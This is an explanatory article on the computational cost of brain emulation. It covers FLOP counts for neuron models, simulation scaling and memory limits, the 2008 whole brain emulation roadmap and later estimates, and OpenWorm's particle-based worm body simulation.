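# The computational cost of simulating brains, bodies and their physical surroundings

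## How the cost of a simulation is counted

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, what the cells of a nervous system do. Neuroscientists write such programs to test their theories of how brains work. Some researchers also want to use them to create a general artificial intelligence by copying a natural one, with a simulated brain that controls a simulated body in a simulated world. Even if someone had all the biological data for such a copy, its usefulness would still depend on how fast a computer could run it. If the computer took a month to simulate one second, the copy would be of little use to anybody who wanted to talk to it.

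A simulation's slowdown factor is clock time divided by biological time, which is the time that passes inside the simulation. At a factor of 100, one simulated second takes 100 seconds to run. At a factor below 1, the simulation runs faster than real time.

How much there is to calculate depends on what counts as a copy. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the technology from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separate simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs. An emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves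 out, it will probably make one up, because it contains nothing of the brain that held the memory. An emulation has no such shortcut: whatever internal causes its level of detail includes, the computer has to work through. (In its looser everyday sense, "simulation" covers both.)

### What one neuron costs

A neuron is a cell with a voltage across its membrane. When the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, which travels to other neurons through contact points called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, which sets how far an arriving spike pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. A neuron in the cortex may have 10,000 synapses and fire from once to several times a second.

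A digital computer cannot follow a voltage continuously. It cuts time into steps of length $dt$ and works out each new value from the last one. The simplest recipe, Euler's method, is

$$V(t+dt) = V(t) + dt \cdot f(V(t), I(t)),$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the incoming current and $f$ the rule by which the voltage changes. Each addition or multiplication of decimal numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second.

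The models that need the least computation are point neurons, which treat the whole cell as one electrical unit without shape. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the voltage adds up incoming current and leaks back towards rest. When it reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the operations in eleven models and found that leaky integrate-and-fire needed the fewest, with four operations and one comparison per simulated millisecond. His own model adds a second variable for the cell's recovery after a spike and takes 13 operations. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which came from experiments on the squid's giant axon, has one equation for the voltage and three for the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels. Izhikevich counted 1,200 operations for it. Zanichelli and colleagues,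 who also draw on later work, give wider ranges.

| Model | Time step in the 2004 count | FLOP per step | FLOP per simulated ms, 2004 | FLOP per simulated ms, range given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 4 | 4 | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | 13 | 13 | 10 to 40 if run coarsely, up to thousands for accuracy |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 0.1 ms | 120 | 1,200 | a few hundred to well over 1,000 |

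The roughly hundredfold gap between the last two models is less certain than it looks. About a factor of ten comes from the equations and another ten from the time step. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long solved all three models with three numerical methods to find the time step each needs for an accurate answer. The leaky integrate-and-fire model still needed the least computation, but the other two needed about the same amount. Izhikevich's 13 operations are therefore enough only for a rough solution. He was also ranking his own model, though his criticism of integrate-and-fire has merit, because a model with one variable and a fixed threshold cannot fire in bursts or adapt to a steady input, and real cortical neurons do both.

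Real neurons have long branching extensions (dendrites) along which the voltage varies. A compartment model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Modellers commonly keep each segment to a tenth or a twentieth of the distance over which a voltage fades, so that neighbouring segments differ by only about 5%. Each compartment takes roughly as much computation as a point neuron of the same type, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a full compartment model takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much. It is unclear whether simulations need that much detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations.

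All of this comes down to one product:

$$\text{FLOP per simulated second} = \text{entities} \times \text{FLOP per update} \times \text{updates per simulated second}.$$

Simulating a million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with a 0.1 ms time step, at 120 FLOP per neuron per step and $10^4$ steps per second, takes $10^6 \times 120 \times 10^4 = 1.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP for each simulated second. Dividing this by the rate the computer actually sustains, say $10^{12}$ FLOP/s, gives a slowdown factor of 1.2. A million integrate-and-fire neurons with a 1 ms step would need $4 \times 10^9$ FLOP per simulated second and run 250 times faster than real time on the same computer.

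The same product gives the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, with joints, patches of muscle or cells of air and water as the entities. These simulations don't have to run in real time unless the brain controls a robot in a real room. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if the simulated brain runs slowly, its simulated world can slow down by the same factor, which reduces the FLOP/s that the world needs in proportion.

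### Updates and deliveries

So far the neurons have not been talking to one another. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review that first appeared in 2007, add the traffic between them. In a time-driven simulation, where every neuron gets an update at every tick of the clock, the cost of one second of biological time is of the order of

$$c_U \frac{N}{dt} + c_P \, F N p.$$

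Here $N$ is the number of neurons, $dt$ the time step in seconds, $F$ the average number of spikes that a neuron fires per second and $p$ the number of synapses per neuron. The cost of updating one neuron once is $c_U$, and the cost of delivering one spike to one target is $c_P$. The first term is the basic product again. The second is the cost of delivering spikes, since $N$ neurons each fire $F$ spikes per second and every spike goes to $p$ targets.

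The first term leaves out synapses, although each has a state of its own that changes between spikes, because a program can track their combined effect instead. Suppose that the effect $g_i$ of synapse $i$ decays with time constant $\tau_s$, so that $\tau_s \, dg_i/dt = -g_i$, and jumps by the weight $w_i$ when a spike arrives. If all the synapses on a neuron share the same $\tau_s$, their sum $g$ follows the same equation, so the program can store only $g$ and add $w_i$ to it at each arrival. Updating each synapse separately would take 100 million updates per neuron per second for 10,000 synapses at 10,000 steps per second. Brette and colleagues warn that combining the synapses this way fails for those that saturate and for those with NMDA receptors, whose response is not linear.

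A neuron simulated with $dt$ = 0.1 ms, $p$ = 10,000 and one spike per second needs 10,000 updates and causes 10,000 deliveries per simulated second. An update usually takes more computation than a delivery, so updates make up most of the total. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, updates take about 40,000 FLOP and deliveries 10,000, if a delivery is a single addition. At 10 spikes per second, deliveries rise to 100,000 FLOP and exceed updates. For a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, updates take 1.2 million FLOP and would still exceed deliveries at that rate, at least when only arithmetic is counted.

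A longer time step reduces the computation, since doubling $dt$ halves the first term, but it also reduces accuracy. Brette and colleagues simulated a network of 225 integrate-and-fire neurons with a fixed pattern of input, and compared runs at different steps with an event-driven run that used exact spike times. Depending on the method and the step, synchronized firing across most of the network came late, disappeared, or appeared where there should have been none. Average firing rates hardly changed. But when synapses could strengthen or weaken according to the order of spikes, one way brains are thought to learn, even the average rate and the spread of synaptic weights depended on the precision. A copy that is meant to learn therefore needs a carefully chosen $dt$. Ion channels open in about 0.1 ms, which suggests a step of similar length.

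An event-driven simulation gets rid of the clock tick altogether. The program keeps a queue of coming spikes, jumps straight to the next one and updates only the neurons that it touches. The cost per simulated second, in the form in which Sandberg and Bostrom give it, is

$$(c_U + c_S + c_Q) \, F N p,$$

where $c_S$ is the cost of calculating when a neuron will next fire and $c_Q$ the cost of putting events into the queue and taking them out. The time step is gone from the formula, and a silent neuron costs nothing. The saving is smaller than one might hope, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs is hardly ever left alone. At one spike per second from each input, something arrives every $1/(Fp)$ = 0.1 ms on average, which is the time step of the other method, and Sandberg and Bostrom judge the two about equally fast. The method also needs a formula for the neuron's state at any future moment,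 and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations do not provide one.

NEST, a widely used open-source simulator, combines the schemes. According to *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck*, it typically updates neurons every 0.1 ms but updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, because a neuron receives many spikes while any single synapse carries few.

### Work that can be shared and steps that cannot

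A simulation can be slow because there is too much work or because the work has to be done in order. Spending more money helps much less in the second case.

Within one time step, a thousand processors can each update a thousandth of the neurons. But nobody can calculate step 501 before step 500, whose results it starts from. At 0.1 ms there are 10,000 steps to a simulated second, one after another. *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* reports the proportionality directly from measurements: clock time grows with biological time divided by $dt$. If the computer needs a clock time $\tau$ for one step, however many processors share it, then

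$$\text{slowdown factor} = \tau / dt.$$

With $\tau$ at 1 ms and $dt$ at 0.1 ms, the simulation runs ten times slower than real time. To go faster, the machine must finish each step sooner, so the shortest $\tau$ it can achieve determines the minimum slowdown factor.

What keeps $\tau$ from shrinking to nothing is mostly communication, since after a round of updates the processors must tell each other which neurons fired. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, write the run time on $n$ processors as calculation plus communication. For one common way of passing the messages round a ring it is

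$$T = \frac{\alpha}{n} + \beta(n-1) + \gamma\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The first term is the calculation time, which shrinks as more processors share the work. The second grows with every processor added to the ring, and the third levels off at $\gamma$. With invented values of ten seconds of calculation ($\alpha$), a millisecond of delay per extra processor ($\beta$) and a negligible $\gamma$, one processor takes 10 seconds, a hundred take 0.2, and two hundred take 0.25. The simulation runs fastest with about $\sqrt{\alpha/\beta}$ processors, and adding more slows it down.

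A spike takes time to reach its target, so a processor can wait as long as the shortest delay in the network before sending its spikes to other processors. This reduces communication a little. Zenke and Gerstner set the delay at 0.8 ms, which allows one exchange for every eight steps, or 1,250 per simulated second. Even so, they found it hard to run networks of several thousand neurons much faster than ten times real time on ordinary computers. At that speed, each round of eight steps and one exchange must finish in 80 microseconds. Their machines are twelve years old and the figure is out of date, but faster processors do not remove the communication terms from the formula.

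Engineers measure how well a program uses a larger machine in two ways. Strong scaling is the gain in speed when the number of processors increases and the problem stays the same. Weak scaling is how well the program maintains its speed when the problem and the machine grow together. With good weak scaling, a machine ten times larger simulates ten times as many neurons at the same slowdown factor, so the size of a simulated network doesn't indicate how fast it runs. Making a simulation of a given brain run faster requires strong scaling, which is limited by the floor.

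Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes a 2006 run on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer with 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses. Speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 there was an overhead of 23%. One simulated second took 5,942 seconds. The roadmap's figure of 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron is the machine's nominal speed divided by the number of neurons, so it applies to each second of running time, not each simulated second. Over the whole run, this comes to a capacity of about 3 billion FLOP per neuron for one simulated second. By Izhikevich's count, six Hodgkin-Huxley compartments should need about 7 million. Much of the difference comes from the synapses, which made up most of the load, but part of it is probably capacity that the program could not use.

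### The memory wall

Much of a processor's capacity goes unused while it waits for data. To deliver a spike, a processor has to fetch a weight from memory, add it to a running total and store the result, so it moves several numbers to perform one addition. Processors have gained speed faster than the connections that supply them with data, and engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. A FLOP count leaves out the time spent waiting for data.

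A small experiment in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics* is consistent with this. It compares two networks of 12,500 neurons in NEST, identical except that the excitatory neurons of one have a second compartment. Each neuron had 1,250 synapses and fired about 1.2 times a second, so at NEST's usual time step it needed 10,000 updates and about 1,500 spike deliveries per simulated second. The two networks ran at comparable speed, although by a count of arithmetic the second compartment should have slowed the program noticeably. The paper's explanation is that spike exchange and synapses usually take up most of the run time. If so, a delivery must take far longer than its one addition suggests, and $c_P$, measured in seconds, may well be larger than $c_U$, the reverse of what the worked example above assumes.

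A simulation can also run out of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or around $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes in total. A single Blackwell Ultra graphics processor can do the arithmetic in real time, but it holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven of them to fit in memory. For mammalian brains, they name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which data pass between chips) as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power. Splitting the mouse model over several chips provides enough memory but adds interconnect traffic, because every spike that crosses from one chip to another has to use the interconnect. The amount of traffic depends on the hardware and on which neurons connect to which, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not estimate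 it.

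## The 2008 roadmap and its eleven levels of detail

The number of entities in a brain simulation can vary by many powers of ten, depending on whether it represents single molecules, synapses or groups of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the possibilities into eleven levels of detail, adapting a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007.

Level 1 is information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI, and level 2 is a map of brain regions and their connections. Level 3 models the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, mostly point neurons. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds ion channels, currents and voltages in each compartment of each cell. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and the small molecules of the cell's metabolism. Level 7 adds proteins and gene expression,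 level 8 adds how proteins combine, and level 9 adds where the combined proteins are in the cell. Level 10 models every molecule, and level 11 includes quantum interactions.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the processing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail, but give no totals for levels 1, 2 and 11. They leave out the body and its surroundings, which they expect to need only a fraction of the brain's computation. The table below lists the eight levels with totals, with an extra column for the product of entities, FLOP and steps. The last column shows the earliest years in which a million dollars would buy the printed total, depending on whether prices fall quickly or slowly.

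| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s, multiplied out | FLOP/s, as printed | Year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | $10^{13}$ connections | 1 | $10^2$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{15}$ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4. Spiking network | $10^{15}$ connections | 10 | $10^3$ | $10^{19}$ | $10^{18}$ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments | $10^3$, per step or per ms | $10^4$ | $10^{22}$ or $10^{21}$ | $10^{22}$ | 2033 or 2068 |
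| 6. Metabolome | $10^{18}$ concentrations | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | $10^{19}$ concentrations | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | 2048 or 2093 |
| 8. Protein complexes | $10^{20}$ states | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^{27}$ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9. Locations of complexes | $10^{21}$ states | $10^3$ | $10^6$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{30}$ | 2063 or 2119 |
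| 10. Single molecules | $10^{25}$ molecules | $10^3$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{43}$ | $10^{43}$ | 2111 or 2201 |

### Multiplying the rows out

The printed total in the spiking row is ten times too low, because the product of $10^{15}$, 10 and $10^3$ is $10^{19}$. The electrophysiology row is ambiguous, because Sandberg and Bostrom write 1,000 FLOP per millisecond per compartment but also list 10,000 steps per second. Taken literally, the first figure gives $10^{15} \times 10^3 \times 10^3 = 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. The printed $10^{22}$ follows if each compartment needs 1,000 FLOP at every step. The literal reading fits better with Izhikevich's count of 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. If the literal reading is right, electrophysiology takes a hundred times as much computation as the corrected spiking total, while the printed totals differ by a factor of ten thousand.

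Neither problem changes the dates much. Each factor of ten adds 3.7 years on the fast price trend and 6.4 on the slow one, so the corrected spiking total would become affordable around 2023 or 2048 instead of 2019 or 2042.

A larger weakness of the spiking row is that the program updates every synapse every millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. At Izhikevich's 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, $10^{11}$ neurons need $1.3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If each neuron fires once a second and delivering a spike to a synapse takes one addition, the $10^{15}$ synapses need another $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. The total is several thousand times smaller than $10^{19}$ FLOP/s, at the same level of detail.

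The estimate in the metabolome row may be too high for a similar reason. It assumes a hundred concentrations in each of $10^{16}$ compartments, and that the program updates all of them 10,000 times a second. Some chemical signals change much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues mention experiments that track the neurotransmitter dopamine to within about 100 milliseconds. If a signal changes no faster than this, a hundred updates a second should be enough, which would take a hundredth of the computation.

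### Which level is enough

A coarse model can replace a detailed one when the large-scale behaviour of a system does not depend on what happens at smaller scales. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following its atoms. An emulator can run the software of an old computer without simulating the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid has no scale separation, so nobody can predict its large-scale flow without simulating the small scale.

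Nobody knows whether the brain has such a cut-off or, if it does, at which level. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has none. They cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This is an argument against level 3, which averages over groups of neurons, and a weaker one against level 4, which already includes the spikes of every neuron.

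In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that an emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell, adapting proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computation. Others wanted at least level 5 for a person's individual properties. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, so the poll reflects the judgement of a small group.

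The level of detail needed also depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A general artificial intelligence needs only the first, so the arguments about individuality matter less for it. However, the first emulation may need more detail than later ones, because its builders will not yet know what they can leave out. More detail also makes up for missing knowledge. Simulating molecules takes an enormous amount of computation but relies on well-understood mechanics, whereas modelling brain regions takes little computation but requires a theory of what each region does, which nobody has.

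Later work has not settled the matter. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is to imitate a single neuron. They trained artificial neural networks of a fixed size (*FCI neuron TCNs*, which accompany their paper on human cortical neurons) to predict the spikes and voltage of 24 detailed neuron models from synaptic input. They rated a neuron as more complex when the network predicted its spikes less accurately, and found that branching dendrites and the nonlinear responses of synapses both add to this complexity. A point neuron has no dendrites, so it leaves out some of what the cell does with its inputs, but measuring single cells cannot show whether a whole brain would behave differently without that processing.

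Andregg (2023) was more optimistic in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, a talk at another workshop. He suggested that the computation may be less of a challenge than people assume, especially if simulating circuits is enough, which is disputed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for matching the brain's abilities, but estimates of this kind do not determine how much detail a copy of the brain's parts needs.

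### What a million dollars buys

The roadmap's totals for required computing power differ by a factor of ten million between levels 4 and 6, the range the workshop favoured. No other single choice makes as large a difference. A billion-dollar budget buys a thousand times more computing power than a million-dollar one, and running the simulation 1,000 times slower reduces the power required by the same factor. Event-driven synapses can cut the computation by a factor of a few thousand at level 4, but they help little with the chemistry of level 6, which continues between spikes.

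Sandberg and Bostrom turned the totals into dates by extrapolating past prices. Computing power per dollar had risen tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers. At these rates, a ten-million-fold increase takes 26 years for supercomputers and 45 years for commodity computers. For a project that could spend a billion dollars, they subtracted about 11 or 19 years, respectively, from every date.

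The slow trend has been roughly right so far. Under it, a billion dollars would buy $10^{18}$ FLOP/s in 2023. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer of this class at $600 million. At that price, a million dollars buys about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, around 350 times less than the fast trend's projection for 2019.

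The fast trend was too optimistic from the start. According to the roadmap, a million dollars could already buy $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom support this date with the example of Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had just reached $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, but it cost far more than a million dollars.

AI chips offer more computation for the money, at lower precision. Colossus, a cluster that the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, has a theoretical capacity of over $10^{20}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or about $10^{15}$ per chip. If a chip costs $30,000, a million dollars buys 33 of them and roughly $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, excluding the cost of the building and cables. Newer chips would have to provide about thirty times as much computation per dollar to reach the printed spiking total on the same budget, and about three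 hundred times as much to reach the corrected total.

Memory requirements grow more slowly than processing requirements as models become more detailed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for the spiking network, with eight bytes for each connection, and 10,000 terabytes for electrophysiology, with ten one-byte variables for each compartment. The metabolome needs a million terabytes. They considered processing the more serious problem, but memory is now the tighter limit for the spiking network (level 4). El Capitan is nominally fast enough for the processing total printed for that level, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory could not hold the model.

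### From an unknown level to a spread of dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the necessary level of detail as a random variable. His model ran 100,000 scenarios with randomly drawn values and counted how often each outcome occurred. For each scenario, it drew a level from a bell curve centred near electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level. It also drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every power of ten equally likely. It then looked for the year in which that budget would buy enough computing power, assuming progress in computing eventually levels off.

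The program drew separate dates for the technology to scan a brain and for the neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. An emulation becomes possible in the latest of the three years:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\, T_{\text{scanning}},\, T_{\text{neuroscience}}).$$

In scenarios where emulation arrived, the median year was 2064, and the middle half of the dates ran from 2053 to 2080. Only 2.4% of the probability fell before 2040. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of scenarios, computers never became powerful enough.

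The spread in predicted dates comes largely from uncertainty about the level of detail needed. One standard deviation either side of level 5 covers levels 4 to 6, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require. Assumptions about future hardware prices also matter. With an older set of price data, the median moved to 2059, but in 51% of scenarios the hardware never became good enough. When Sandberg replaced the price curve that levels off with a steady exponential, the median moved to 2115, because the fitted exponential followed the slower long-term trend and missed the faster progress after 2000. He warns that the results are in many ways a combination of his own guesses.

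There may also be a problem with units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than $10^{27}$ MIPS, which he equates roughly with the proteome level. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so this limit is $10^{33}$ instructions per second, while the roadmap lists $10^{26}$ FLOP/s for the proteome. The program may have compared the roadmap's totals with MIPS without converting them. In that case, it overstated the computing power needed by a factor of a million, and its hardware dates are decades too late.

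The order in which the three technologies arrive also affects what happens next. If hardware comes last, the first emulation will use the whole budget, and people will have had years of warning from simulations of smaller animals. If neuroscience comes last and a coarse level of detail is enough, computers may by then be so powerful that a million dollars can run many emulations at once, or a few much faster than real time.

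### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues do not claim to know the necessary level. They calculate the requirements for two scenarios that bracket much of today's modelling:

- Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly after each spike. This is their simplified lower bound.
- Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses with short-term plasticity, which means that recent use makes them weaker or stronger for up to a few seconds. In the model they chose, each spike uses up part of a synapse's resources, which then recover.

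The more complex scenario belongs to level 5 but is much simpler than the roadmap's version, which has $10^{15}$ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. By Izhikevich's count, 86 billion neurons with five compartments each need about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, excluding synapses. That is half the figure Sandberg and Bostrom gave for a network of spiking neurons. Two models at level 5 can therefore differ by a factor of thousands in the computation they need.

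A modern graphics processor could simulate the brain of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, or of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A mouse brain needs a relatively small cluster and a human brain a very large one. The website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the requirements at 5 to 10 × $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the mouse, and about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes for the human. The human FLOP/s figure happens to equal the one in the roadmap's spiking row when that row is multiplied out correctly. In theory, Colossus has ten times the processing power needed for a human brain, but a real simulation would use only part of Colossus's capacity.

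Most of this computation goes into simulating synapses. A mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, so it has about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ synapses. Updating each one every 0.1 milliseconds takes $2.2 \times 10^{15}$ updates per second. At two to five FLOP per update, the synapses alone would account for the whole mouse estimate.

Event-driven synapses remove most of these updates. A synapse that receives one spike a second needs one update per second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues find that this reduces the total by several orders of magnitude for every animal they consider, even though the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still need regular updates. They probably assumed event-driven synapses for their much lower mouse figure, around $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. The reduction is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates.

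NEST already makes this saving, but programs that run on graphics processors still mostly lack event-driven operations. Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of neurons, have these operations built in. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, has capacity for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is many more neurons than a mouse has, but only a little over half as many synapses.

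Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit arithmetic, which could cause trouble with short time steps. Near −65 millivolts, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.0625 millivolts apart. A neuron at that voltage, 5 millivolts above rest and with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, should leak 0.025 millivolts in a step of 0.1 milliseconds. The computer would round this to zero, and the voltage would never return to rest. Programmers can avoid the problem by storing the voltage with more digits or as a difference from rest, but a chip may not run every part of the calculation at its 16-bit speed.

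The two scenarios also leave out much of the biology, including long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that is the likely basis of memory. Without it, an emulation could not form new memories, a serious defect in anything meant to be a general intelligence. Adding plasticity may require only modest extra computation. If a synapse's weight changes according to the order in which its two neurons fire, an event-driven program has to update the weight when either neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of updates.

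The computation that the other omissions would add is harder to estimate. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. They will add little if a few slowly changing concentrations per brain region are enough to represent them, but if every compartment needs its own chemistry, the total moves towards the metabolome row. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave out the computation needed to fit a model to experimental data before it can run, because it varies too much between models for a general estimate.

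More computing power will not reveal which of these things matter. According to the report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle to better emulations is a shortage of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. This is compatible with the roadmap's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is enough.

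Researchers can use small brains to test how much detail a model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed running the same brain at several resolutions and checking where the results begin to differ. The 2025 summary estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could be possible within a decade. With good recordings from the same animal, researchers could remove ion channels, neuromodulators or dendrites from the model one at a time and see whether it still behaves like the original.

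## A worm and a fly with simulated bodies

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. By Izhikevich's count, simulating 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes about $4 \times 10^8$ FLOP per simulated second, which any phone can manage. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, so processing power is probably not the only obstacle.

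OpenWorm, a project run mostly by volunteers, has been trying since 2011 to simulate a worm in order to understand how its behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014, *OpenWorm*). The simulation needs a body as well as a nervous system, because a worm moves by bending against the water or gel around it.

### A worm made of particles

A worm has no skeleton. It is an elastic tube full of fluid under pressure, and the pressure keeps the wall taut so that the muscles have something to pull against. OpenWorm's body program, Sibernetic, reproduces this arrangement. Palyanov, Khayrulin and Larson (2018), in *Three-dimensional simulation of the Caenorhabditis elegans body and muscle cells*, describe the method, smoothed particle hydrodynamics, which treats a liquid as a crowd of particles that push on their neighbours. The density at particle $i$ is a weighted sum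 over the particles near it,

$$\rho_i = \sum_j m_j \, W(r_{ij}, h),$$

where $m_j$ is the mass of particle $j$, $r_{ij}$ its distance from $i$, and $W$ a weight that falls to zero at distance $h$. Pressure and viscosity come from similar sums.

At each time step, the program finds every particle's neighbours, adds up the forces and predicts where the particles will go. If they would end up too crowded, it raises the pressure there and predicts again, usually three to seven times, until the density is nearly constant, and then it moves them. Springs join the particles of the body wall, and a signal to one of the 96 muscle units stiffens the springs in that unit. A stiffer spring pulls harder only if it is already stretched, and the internal pressure presumably does the stretching.

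*DD001*, a design document for the project (Palyanov and Khayrulin, 2026), uses about 100,000 particles for an adult worm: 50,000 for the fluid inside it, 40,000 for the body wall and 10,000 for the surfaces around it. The time step is 20 microseconds, so a simulated second takes 50,000 steps, five times as many as a neuron model with the usual 0.1 ms step. With a longer step, stiff springs and high pressures would push particles past their resting positions, further each time, until the worm flew apart. Halving the distance between particles multiplies their number by eight, and if the time step must also be halved, the computation grows sixteenfold.

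The running times come from several sources, and they measure different things:

| Run | Simulated time | Clock time | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype, body only | 1/3 s | 72 hours | about 780,000 |
| Default run of the whole package | 15 ms | 5 to 10 minutes | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| Long run, project's own estimate | 200 s | about 10 hours | 180 |
| New version for Apple chips, one step | 20 µs | 2.7 ms | 135 |

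Gizmodo reported the first, for a swimming worm with pre-programmed muscles and no neurons. The second is from OpenWorm's instructions for new users and is probably largely start-up and output time, because the run is only 15 ms long. The third, in OpenWorm's *DD017 Hybrid Mechanistic ML Framework*, is the most useful, because a biologist would want a long run. The last may be for a worm with fewer particles, since Palyanov and Khayrulin list the speed without a particle count. None of them is a proper benchmark, but a factor of between one and two hundred seems a fair summary of the current program.

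Nearly all of that time goes to simulating the body. With 100,000 particles and 50,000 steps per simulated second, the program makes $5 \times 10^9$ particle updates. If each particle has 30 neighbours, each pair takes 20 FLOP and the program goes through all the pairs five times per step, the body needs about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per simulated second. The 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, at 120 FLOP each per step, need about $7 \times 10^9$, roughly two thousand times less, even if they advance in steps of 0.005 ms, the interval at which they pass signals to the muscles. These are rough figures, but OpenWorm also names the particles as the bottleneck.

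Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that a body needs far less computation than a brain is wrong by a wide margin for this worm, partly because its brain is so small and partly because the project chose a very detailed body. The assumption may well hold for a human.

A faster chip would give only a limited speedup. To keep up with a living worm, the computer would have to finish each step in 20 microseconds, including the search for neighbours and all the rounds of pressure correction, which have to run one after another. That would leave two or three microseconds for each round, about as long as a graphics processor takes to start a new calculation. Running 180 times slower than real time, the program performs around $8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s by the estimate above, a fraction of a percent of what a large graphics processor can do.

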